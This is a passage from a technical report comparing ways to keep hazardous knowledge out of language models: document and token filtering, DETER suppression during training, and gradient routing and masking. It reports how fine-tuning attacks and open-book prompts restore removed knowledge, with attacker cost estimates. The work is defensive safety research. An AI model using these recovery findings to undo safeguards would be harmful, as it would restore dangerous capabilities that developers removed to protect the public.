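To measure how well their models could use facts from a prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, with Claude's help, from the abstracts of forget-domain papers. The "closed-book" version gives a model only the question, and the "open-book" version adds the abstract, which contains the answer.

The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as we would expect, since they can still use information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented most of this success, because it disrupts how a model processes the subject as well as its stored knowledge. But no defence worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book prompts.

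This matters less than it may seem for simple questions, because anyone who has the abstract can find the answer in it without a model. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about models that can search the web. The test doesn't measure the more worrying case, where a user supplies several papers and the model helps turn them into a working plan.

The weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could filter the training data, then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers.

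### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to accept or reject a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Models can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a few French words.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filter individual tokens instead. Their forget domain is medicine, chosen as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, and their retain domain includes biology. They train models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compare two ways of handling medical tokens.

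The first is loss masking, where the model reads the token but is not trained to predict it. The training loss becomes

L = −Σ_i m_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

where x_i is the token at position i, and m_i is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted a catheter before lunch", and suppose that the classifier marks "inserted a catheter" as medical. If the model gives "catheter" a probability of one in a thousand, the loss at that word would normally be 6.9, and training would make the word more probable. Masking multiplies the 6.9 by zero, so this error has no effect on the weights.

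However, the model still receives "catheter" as input when it predicts "before" and "lunch". If knowledge about catheters helps it predict those words, training will strengthen that knowledge. Loss masking is the closest equivalent language models have to SAGD's selective omission, which has the same weakness because its denoiser can use the omitted frequency band as a clue to the rest of the picture.

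Removal closes the leak by also replacing each medical token with a blank marker. The model then reads "The nurse", three blanks and "before lunch". It never sees the medical words, so removal is a fine-grained form of data filtering. The disadvantage of removal is that the surrounding text makes less sense.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens harms a model's other knowledge less than filtering whole documents. They trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, which was the target of the filtering, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering.

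In the largest models, token filtering brought scores on two sets of medical exam questions down to about the level of guessing. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't fall noticeably. When the filtered models answered health questions in their own words, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some were obvious nonsense, such as a description of bone cysts as bacteria. Others were fluent but false, and could mislead a user who doesn't know that the developer filtered out medical text.

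### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for removal in the 1.8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. They measure the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the unfiltered model would need one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the filtered one.

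The ratio is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Suppose, for illustration, that an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to a medical loss about 56% above normal, since 7,000^0.05 is about 1.56. A 30-fold slowdown, which is less than 1/200 as large, corresponds to a medical loss about 19% above normal.

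These results don't show what it would take to restore the missing knowledge. The slowdown applies to learning from ordinary web text after a filter has removed nearly all the medicine. An attacker can fine-tune only on medical papers, and can start with a model already trained on English, chemistry and biology, which has much less to learn than a new model would.

To measure recovery separately, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until its loss on medical text matched the unfiltered model's. They did the same with an unfiltered model that had been treated with RMU. The amounts of text needed at 1.8 billion parameters were as follows.

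| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

By this measure, removal is about nine times as durable as document filtering, a much smaller advantage than the slowdown figures might suggest. Loss masking gives less than a quarter of removal's protection. This fits the idea that a model learns a good deal from words in its input that it isn't trained to predict, although Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation directly.

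Testing the models only before fine-tuning would also have overstated how well RMU worked. RMU would have ranked first, because its loss on medical text was much higher than that of the filtered models. Once fine-tuning began, its loss dropped almost immediately, while theirs fell gradually.

The two measures move in opposite directions as models grow. The slowdown gets larger, which makes filtering look more effective, but the fine-tuning needed for recovery gets smaller as a fraction of the original training. This fraction shrinks for every safeguard but fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning increases with model size.

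### Mistakes by the filter

A filter can miss hazardous documents or catch harmless ones. Its recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are hazardous. In a test that included web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%.

The precision would be much lower on ordinary training data, because hazardous documents are rare on the web but made up more than a third of the documents available for testing the filters. Suppose that a million web documents include 5,000 hazardous ones. The blocklist flags 8.42% of documents, so it would remove 84,200. With a recall of 98%, 4,900 of those would be hazardous and the other 79,300 harmless, which is a precision of about 6%.

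Suppose a classifier then checks the flagged documents and correctly identifies 95% of the hazardous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. The developer loses only 7,930 harmless documents instead of 79,300. But the classifier wrongly clears 245 hazardous documents, which raises the number that reach the model from 100 to 345. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more of these but also remove more harmless text.

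In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the extra leaks did little harm. A model trained on data filtered by the blocklist and the classifier in both phases scored 25.7% on the cloze test, compared with 24.4% for the blocklist alone and 36.3% without a filter. It also did slightly better on average on the general knowledge tests. A modest loss of recall was therefore worth accepting, at least for a model of this size.

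Rathi and Radford found that token filtering is sensitive to classifier errors. They flipped a random share of their best classifier's decisions before training, and the first few added errors did the most damage. Even without added errors, the classifier disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, which were themselves imperfect. Those labels came from sparse autoencoders, whose features they used to find medical words and phrases.

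Their remedy is to filter more aggressively and train a bigger model. Suppose a low threshold removes 99% of medical text and 40% of biology. A large enough model can learn most of biology from the remaining 60%, but it has only 1% of the medical text to learn from. In their experiments, with models of up to 521 million parameters, aggressive filtering gave a better balance between the two domains as models grew. It also made the models worse at everything than lighter filtering did, so the developer needs more computation to make up for the lost quality.

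This remedy depends on large models not learning too much from the last 1%. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters and O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion, while the largest open-weight models now have nearly 3 trillion. Filtering could become less effective in models larger than those tested in either study.

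Good labels will also be harder to get for real hazards than for medicine, where much stronger models could label the text. Token filtering has an advantage here because it copes better with poor labels. When Rathi and Radford trained a large token classifier on the output of a small, weak one, the large classifier became more accurate than the small one, which did not happen with document classifiers. Token classifiers also worked nearly as well when the training labels covered whole sentences or documents instead of single words.

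### Does a model need to know what it should refuse?

One objection to filtering is that a model has to know harmful content to recognise it. A model that has never seen a slur may repeat one without any sign that it is offensive. Studies of toxic text support this. According to Rathi and Radford, Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text produced less of it, but were harder to teach to respond correctly to toxic requests.

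If the same were true of dangerous knowledge, a filtered model might confidently give nonsensical answers to questions about weapons, and a developer would struggle to make it refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then giving them new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering gave the worst result, because the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. So filtering can interfere with refusal training, but a lack of knowledge does not generally cause the problem, since the models with the least medical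 knowledge learned to refuse best.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model only needs to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones to refuse medical questions. Their models can do this, and a simple linear classifier could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well with a filtered model's activations as with an unfiltered model's. It had more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to teach it to answer questions about one branch of medicine and refuse those about another.

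This answer doesn't apply to toxicity. Insults and threats mostly use common words, which will still appear in harmless training sentences however carefully the developer filters. A sentence is toxic because of how it uses those words, so a model can't recognise toxicity by its unfamiliarity and has to learn from examples how toxic sentences differ from harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. Filtering did not consistently make the models harder to attack by fine-tuning, and they were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special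 knowledge.

That proposal fits the available results, but none of these studies varied the kind of content while keeping the model, filter and attacks the same. The toxicity experiments also used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments. Still, a developer who wants a polite model has good reason to leave some rude text in the training data, train the model afterward to behave well, and filter out only facts and methods.

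### Filtering in a released model

Many leading developers filter their training data for safety to some extent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed and how well it worked. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers trained classifiers to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford describe the resulting filter as highly effective.

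The Chinese company Moonshot AI has given an unusually clear comparison for a model that people use. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data while keeping general coding skills, because it did not want to release open weights with more hacking ability than any existing model, open or closed. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data of an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. It then removed the security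 material from both stages.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

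The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and a hacker with the released model would still succeed at most of these tasks. Moonshot's aim was more limited, and the company says the released model remains behind the best closed models. The filtering also dropped the model below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

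The effect was small partly because Moonshot filtered late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the data from the start of training.

Hacking also depends less on specific facts than answering the biology questions does. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding tasks that teach that skill. A stricter filter would have to remove ordinary programming too, which is much of the reason for using the model.

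## Can a model be trained against the examples it should not learn?

Suppression uses the documents that filtering would discard, adding training steps that make the model worse at predicting them. Researchers first tried this with generative adversarial networks (GANs).

### Unwanted images as fakes

Kong and Chaudhuri's redaction treats unwanted images as fakes when a finished GAN resumes training. Two earlier methods did so from the start. The first is Rumi-GAN, which Asokan and Seelamantula (2020) introduced in *Teaching a GAN What Not to Learn* and named after the Persian poet. Its discriminator sees three kinds of image and minimises

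L_D = −( α⁺ E_wanted[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))] + α⁻ E_unwanted[log(1 − D(x))] )

D(x) is the score, between 0 and 1, that the discriminator gives image x, and each E is an average over one kind of image. The first term rewards high scores for real images that the developer wants. The second rewards low scores for the generator's output, and together they make up the ordinary GAN loss. The new third term rewards low scores for unwanted real images. The constants α⁺ and α⁻ set the weights of the wanted and unwanted real images. With α⁻ at 1, an unwanted image that scores 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds 0.1. The generator is trained to produce images that score high, so imitating unwanted images doesn't help it do so.

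Asokan and Seelamantula tested a version that uses squared errors instead of logarithms. With even digits as the wanted images and odd digits as the unwanted ones, it produced sharper even digits than an ordinary GAN trained on even digits alone. But the ordinary GAN was trained without any odd digits, so filtering had already removed the unwanted content. The negative examples mainly improved image quality, and they helped most when wanted images were scarce. With only 200 examples of one digit and the other nine digits as negatives, the average FID was 118.9, compared with 128.6 for a GAN trained on the 200 examples alone.

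In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) made negatives by damaging good images, for example by cutting a photograph into quarters and shuffling them. They labelled these negatives as fake, along with the generator's output. They prove that if none of the negatives could be a real image, a perfect generator with unlimited data still learns the true distribution. The negatives therefore matter only when data or networks are limited, as they always are in practice. On CIFAR-10, using shuffled quarters as negatives improved FID from 18.64 to 12.61. Using mirror images worsened it to 124.32, because a mirrored photograph is still plausible, and training against examples that belong in the retain domain can do serious damage.

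One test by Sinha and colleagues comes closer to excluding content. A GAN trained only on pictures of six dots produced pictures with two to eight dots. When they added pictures of four, five and seven dots as negatives, the output settled on six. Filtering could not have achieved this, since the original training data contained no pictures with the wrong number of dots.

### What the small experiments leave open

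Later tests of the same approach gave mixed results. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) compared GANs on 12 design problems, using designs that break a rule as negatives. Treating these as fakes lowered the average share of invalid output on all 12, though only from 94.0% to 93.5% for ship hulls. On four problems, the output also matched the valid designs significantly less well than an ordinary GAN's. Regenwetter and colleagues attribute this to the generator avoiding valid designs that are close to invalid ones, which in this report's terms are the part of the retain domain nearest the forget domain.

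In *Controllable Game Level Generation*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2024) used Rumi-GAN to generate Super Mario Bros. levels. Training it with unplayable levels as examples to avoid raised the share of playable levels from 67.8% to 72%. When levels also had to contain an exact number of pipes, and the examples to avoid included levels that failed either or both conditions, the share that met both fell from 24.0% to 18.8%. They suspect that the model needs to distinguish between the different kinds of failure.

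Diffusion models have no discriminator, so suppression has to act on the denoiser's own loss. That loss, ℓ, cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, and a developer who simply maximised it on unwanted images would never reach a stopping point. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, instead minimise

−log(1 − e^(−ℓ))

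for those images. This is 2.35 when ℓ is 0.1 but only 0.05 when ℓ is 3, so the push fades once the denoiser does badly on an image.

Takahashi and colleagues trained a model on 25,000 even digits with 2,500 odd ones hidden among them, and had another 2,500 odd digits labelled as unwanted. After ordinary training, 90.4% of the generated digits were even. Training the model against the labelled odd digits while treating everything else as harmless raised this only to 90.8%, because the model was still learning from the hidden ones. They then estimated how much the hidden digits contributed to the loss and subtracted it, as Takagi and Sugiyama do in their sampler. This raised the share to 97.8% but worsened FID from 3.53 to 4.97.

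These results are weak evidence about large models. Every image in the digit experiments is clearly odd or even, whereas medical knowledge is scattered through documents about other things. The experiments had about one labelled odd digit for every ten other training examples, and few developers could match that ratio for a real hazard. They also tested the models only as trained, so they don't show how fast fine-tuning would bring the missing content back.

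### Suppression while a language model learns

Glarou and Jaggi measured that directly. Their method, DETER, combines filtering with suppression during a language model's original training:

1. A classifier scores every document for medical content, and the developer removes the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of all tokens.
2. The highest-scoring of these, amounting to 5% of all tokens, become the suppression set.
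3. The model trains in the ordinary way on the 80% that remains.
4. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on a batch from the suppression set, which raises its loss there.

In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary: θ ← θ − η ∇L(ordinary batch)
suppression: θ ← θ + c η ∇L(medical batch)

where θ is the model's weights, L is the usual loss on the next token, η is the step size and c is the strength of suppression. Glarou and Jaggi set c to 5 for most models, so each suppression step uses five times the current step size.

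The 20% cut, used for filtering, removes 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, although fewer than half of the documents it removes are medical. The 5% cut, used to choose the suppression set, finds only about half of the medical documents, but 94% of what it selects is medical. Precision matters more for the suppression set because the model trains against everything in it. When the filter deletes a harmless document, the model only misses the chance to learn from it, but a harmless document in the suppression set makes the model worse at that subject.

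Real training steps also pass through an optimiser, which adjusts each gradient using a running record of earlier ones. DETER keeps separate records for ordinary and suppression steps, because with a shared record each kind of step would distort the next. In a 224-million-parameter model, sharing the record left the loss on biology abstracts 54.1 above an unfiltered model's, compared with 2.0 for separate records. Sharing also made medicine look more thoroughly suppressed, but nearly all of the extra medical loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model with separate records took longer to recover.

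Suppression adds one training step for every 50, which increases computation by about 2%. Keeping the second record increases memory use by roughly a third to a half.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

Medicine is again the forget domain, with biology as the nearest retain domain. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until its loss on unseen papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached this loss fastest.

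They compared DETER with document filtering alone, token filtering by removal, and RMU applied to a model trained on filtered documents. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each needed.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 |
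| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 |

At the largest size, recovery after DETER takes about 20 times as much text as after document filtering, 14 times as much as after RMU and 9 times as much as after token filtering. The last row reflects more than a change in size, because Glarou and Jaggi also lowered the suppression strength from 5 to 3 for that model and raised the share of tokens that token filtering hides from 15% to 20%. But recovery takes the most text after DETER at every size, and the gap is much wider in the two larger models.

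Such ratios depend heavily on the set-up. At 1.03 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took only about twice as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, compared with about nine times as much in Rathi and Radford's largest model.

### Twenty times a small number

DETER's ratio is impressive mainly because the filtered model needed so little fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used 40,960 tokens per step, so 2.09 million tokens is 51 steps, compared with about two and a half for the filtered model. If a paper runs to 10,000 tokens, an attacker has to find some 200 papers instead of 10. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning would take one data-centre graphics processor about a minute.

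Glarou and Jaggi report that the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to bring the loss back down, or 0.010% of what the model saw in its original training. The developer used an extra 2% of training on suppression, roughly 200 times the attacker's computation. The developer must also do this training before knowing whether anyone will attack, which adds to the attacker's advantage.

However, matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers is easier than recovering medical knowledge. Fine-tuning on PubMed also teaches a model the style and layout of scientific papers, which lowers the loss without teaching any medicine. When the models reached the target loss, Glarou and Jaggi measured their loss on the correct answers to medical questions. The 521-million-parameter filtered model was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model, no better than the gap of 1.37 it started with. The suppressed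 model had improved from 5.33 to 2.32. Neither could answer medical questions as well as the unfiltered model, so for both methods, recovering that ability takes more fine-tuning than the table shows.

DETER compares less well with token filtering under a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two larger models to 0.08% of their original training, or 16 million tokens at the largest size. The suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones, as intended, but by the end they did no worse than models trained with token filtering. DETER's ninefold advantage over token filtering therefore applies to predicting medical papers, but disappears for answering medical questions once the attacker trains for longer.

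The trend with size also changes when we measure recovery as a share of the original training text. From the smallest model to the largest, the text needed to undo DETER grew about fivefold, while the training text grew ninefold. Undoing DETER took between 0.010% and 0.017% of the training text at all four sizes, with no upward trend. The share needed to undo document filtering fell by a factor of about 12, so filtering fell behind the growth of training while DETER roughly kept pace.

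If a share of 0.01% held for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 1.5 billion tokens on the subject. That many are easy to collect for medicine but could exceed everything ever published on a narrow hazard. Four small models are weak evidence for that extrapolation. Glarou and Jaggi say their results do not establish the trend for larger models or for actually dangerous knowledge. They also trained each model only once, did not systematically vary the classifier's quality, and tried a limited range of attacks.

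### The cost to biology and everything else

The next table shows how much each method raised the largest model's loss on correct answers before any fine-tuning, compared with no filtering.

| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
| Filtering and RMU | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 |
| DETER | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 |

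These are averages per token, so a rise of 4.09 means the model typically gives each token of a correct medical answer a probability about 60 times lower. The factor under DETER is 1.8 for biology and 1.2 for general questions. Filtering causes most of the harm to biology, 0.44 of the 0.59 rise. Suppression was less selective in the smallest model, where the rise for biology was 0.49 with filtering and 1.01 with DETER.

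A developer can accept less resistance to fine-tuning in return for less damage to other knowledge. Suppressing only the medical words in each document preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology, but in the smallest model it reduced the fine-tuning needed to recover the medical knowledge from 3.05 times the amount needed after filtering to 2.43 times. Stronger suppression makes recovery harder, but past a certain point it adds little resistance while general performance keeps getting worse.

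The timing of suppression also matters. Glarou and Jaggi compared suppression from the start of training with the same number of suppression steps confined to the last 40%. The late start gave more resistance at all three model sizes they tested, but its advantage shrank at the largest. At 521 million parameters, the late start took 16.0 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as filtering did, compared with 13.5 times for the early start, and it raised the biology loss by 1.02 instead of 0.70. For a larger model, then, starting early keeps about 85% of the resistance and does less harm to neighbouring subjects.

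They suggest that a model early in training has not yet separated the parts it uses for medicine from the parts it uses for everything else, so training it against medical examples damages both. Larger models may separate them sooner. This would explain the pattern, but nobody has looked inside the models to check.

### Why gradient ascent fails after training

Gradient ascent has a bad reputation as an unlearning method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Negative Preference Optimization* how it soon makes a finished language model produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. This happens because the model goes on changing at nearly full speed long after it has stopped predicting the unwanted text. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives it, so the push fades as p approaches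 1. Gradient ascent reverses the push but keeps its size, which is 0.9 when p is 0.1 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves a related result for simple networks, whose weights grow without limit under gradient ascent.

The damage spreads because different subjects share weights. To a first approximation, one ascent step changes the loss on retained text by

c η (g_forget · g_retain)

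where the two g's are the gradients of the loss on forget-domain and retained text. If they point in unrelated directions, the product is close to zero and retained text is safe. If they point the same way, as they probably often do for medicine and biology, the step harms both. *UNO* (2025) identifies this overlap as the way gradient ascent deletes retained knowledge.

Interleaving suppression with ordinary training limits the damage. After each suppression step, the model takes 50 ordinary steps that lower the loss on retained text. These steps repair much of the damage to abilities that medical and retained text share, but little of the damage to medical ability, because the filter has removed nearly all the medical text. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) similarly reports that gradient ascent alone ruins finished models within tens of steps, but that adding a loss term for the retained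 data lets training settle at a stable point.

Gradient ascent can leave a model stable without making the unwanted material much harder to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi also applied it to a finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical documents and a penalty for changing its predictions on retained text. The model remained stable, but recovering the medical knowledge took only about 5% more fine-tuning than after filtering alone, while recovery after DETER took 13.5 times as much as after filtering alone. With similar damage to performance on general text, ascent after training raised the loss on medical papers by about 0.5 above the unfiltered model's, while DETER raised it by 11.1. A finished model apparently can undergo only a little ascent before the side effects become unacceptable. DETER spreads the ascent over several hundred steps and gives the model time to recover from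 the side effects after each.

The loss before fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because RMU raises it a lot and still fails quickly. Another possibility is that changes made after training are shallow. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), gradient ascent on a finished model raises its loss on the forget set but leaves its internal representations largely intact. Suppression during training may instead stop some of those representations from forming. Glarou and Jaggi leave this for future work.

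On the smallest model, they tried six alternatives to plain gradient ascent for suppression, including one that stops lowering a token's probability once it falls below chance, and others that train the model to imitate a weaker one. All gave a worse balance between resistance and general performance. Gradient ascent's lack of a limit wrecks a finished model, but it seems to be an advantage when ordinary training continually corrects its side effects.

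Suppression depends on the filter. In the smallest model, suppression without filtering still made recovery harder, but it harmed general performance much more. We might expect this from Takahashi and colleagues' hidden odd digits. Without the filter, ordinary training steps teach medicine while suppression steps push against it. Glarou and Jaggi warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both, keeping its medical knowledge while producing a high loss on the suppression documents.

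## Can unwanted knowledge be collected in one part of a network and deleted?

Gradient routing lets a model learn the forget domain but steers that learning into a chosen group of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Filtering and suppression instead try to keep the domain out of all the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, hoping it would work better than filtering when nobody can label all the hazardous text.

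### Choosing where learning happens

In ordinary training, every example produces a gradient for every weight. Gradient routing multiplies some of those gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 leaves learning unchanged and a mask of 0 blocks it, but the model still uses all its weights to make predictions.

For language models, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers and train the whole model from scratch. When a word from the forget domain comes up, they reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that most of the learning happens in the added ones. They then delete the added neurons and train briefly on retain-domain text to repair the damage.

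The first test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and treated stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands as the unwanted content. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed more than filtering did, and this was still true after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering held up best against fine-tuning. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

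One experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "influenza" and "vaccine", to a chosen set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but raised it on ordinary web text by 1.94. The deletion became selective only after 32 steps of repair training on web text. After 20 further steps of training on two hazardous texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, compared with 0.03 on web text, although training on two texts is a very mild attempt to restore the deleted knowledge. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the neurons had collected knowledge beyond those words.

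### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before training, they assign a small part of every layer to the forget domain. On Wikipedia, this forget part was one of 32 attention heads (which carry information between words) and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. The other weights form the retain part. Training then works as follows:

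1. For text labelled as forget domain, the model predicts with both parts, but only the forget part learns.
2. For some of the text that clearly belongs to the retain domain, training switches the forget part off, and only the retain part learns. This prepares the model to work without the forget part.
3. For all other text, both parts predict and both learn.
4. After training, the developer sets the forget part to zero.

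Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients partway through the network, which also distorted the gradients of earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues instead computed every gradient normally, then discarded those for the retain part.

We can trace this in a model with one retain weight r and one forget weight f. Its prediction for an input x is (r + m f) x, where m is 1 when the forget part is on and 0 when it is off. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is error × x for r and m × error × x for f. We start with r = 1 and f = 0.5 and use a step size of 0.1.

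| Example | Input and correct answer | Prediction | Gradient for r | Gradient for f | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget, labelled | 2 → 5 | (1 + 0.5) × 2 = 3 | −4, discarded | −4 | r = 1, f = 0.9 |
| Retain, labelled | 1 → 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 | 0, since f is off | r = 1.1, f = 0.9 |
| Forget, unlabelled | 2 → 5 | (1.1 + 0.9) × 2 = 4 | −2 | −2 | r = 1.3, f = 1.1 |

Setting f to zero at the end leaves r at 1.3, so the unlabelled example has leaked 0.2 into the retain part. If a filter had missed the same example, r would have moved by 0.56, because the model without f would have predicted 2.2 instead of 4 and made a larger error.

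Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples builds features in the forget part, and those features then help predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the error that the retain part learns from.

### How much leaks

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, so the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After they deleted the forget part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leak of about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish, whereas a filter that missed the same text would leak all of it. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It also fell as models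 grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny.

Shilov and colleagues also looked at which part of the network unlabelled text would update more. With the masks off, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the forget part than in the retain part, as absorption predicts. But the retain part's updates were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English. Update size therefore can't fully explain why the retain part learned so little Spanish, and they suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

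The method made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through training. When Shilov and colleagues varied the labelling errors, masking generally removed more Spanish than filtering unless the labels caught every Spanish story. Its advantage was largest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the stories. There is less room to improve on a blocklist with 98% recall, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used.

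### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Spanish is easy to separate from English because most of its words are different. Biology is harder to separate from other subjects, since articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some of it. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

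The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high number means the model is bad at the subject.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to neighbouring subjects. The gap between 95% and 99% is larger than it looks, because an ordinary model would need only about a fifth as much computation to match the masked model's biology as to match the weakly filtered model's. But masking harmed neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did. It also made the model slightly worse at general subjects, while the filtered models improved because they used the freed computation to train on other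 articles.

Masking resisted fine-tuning about as well as strict filtering. After either one, it took 92 million biology tokens to bring the model's loss on biology back to an ordinary model's level, compared with 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU. The masked model's weaker general ability might explain some of its resistance, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general ability. In that comparison, the masked model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one at first and then at about the same pace, which suggests that some of its knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

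The ratios between methods are more informative than the token counts, because the counts can differ widely between studies. The 92 million tokens needed for recovery here are about two-thirds of all the biology in the dataset, but Glarou and Jaggi undid filtering in models of similar size with less than 0.2 million tokens of medical papers.

### Several removable modules

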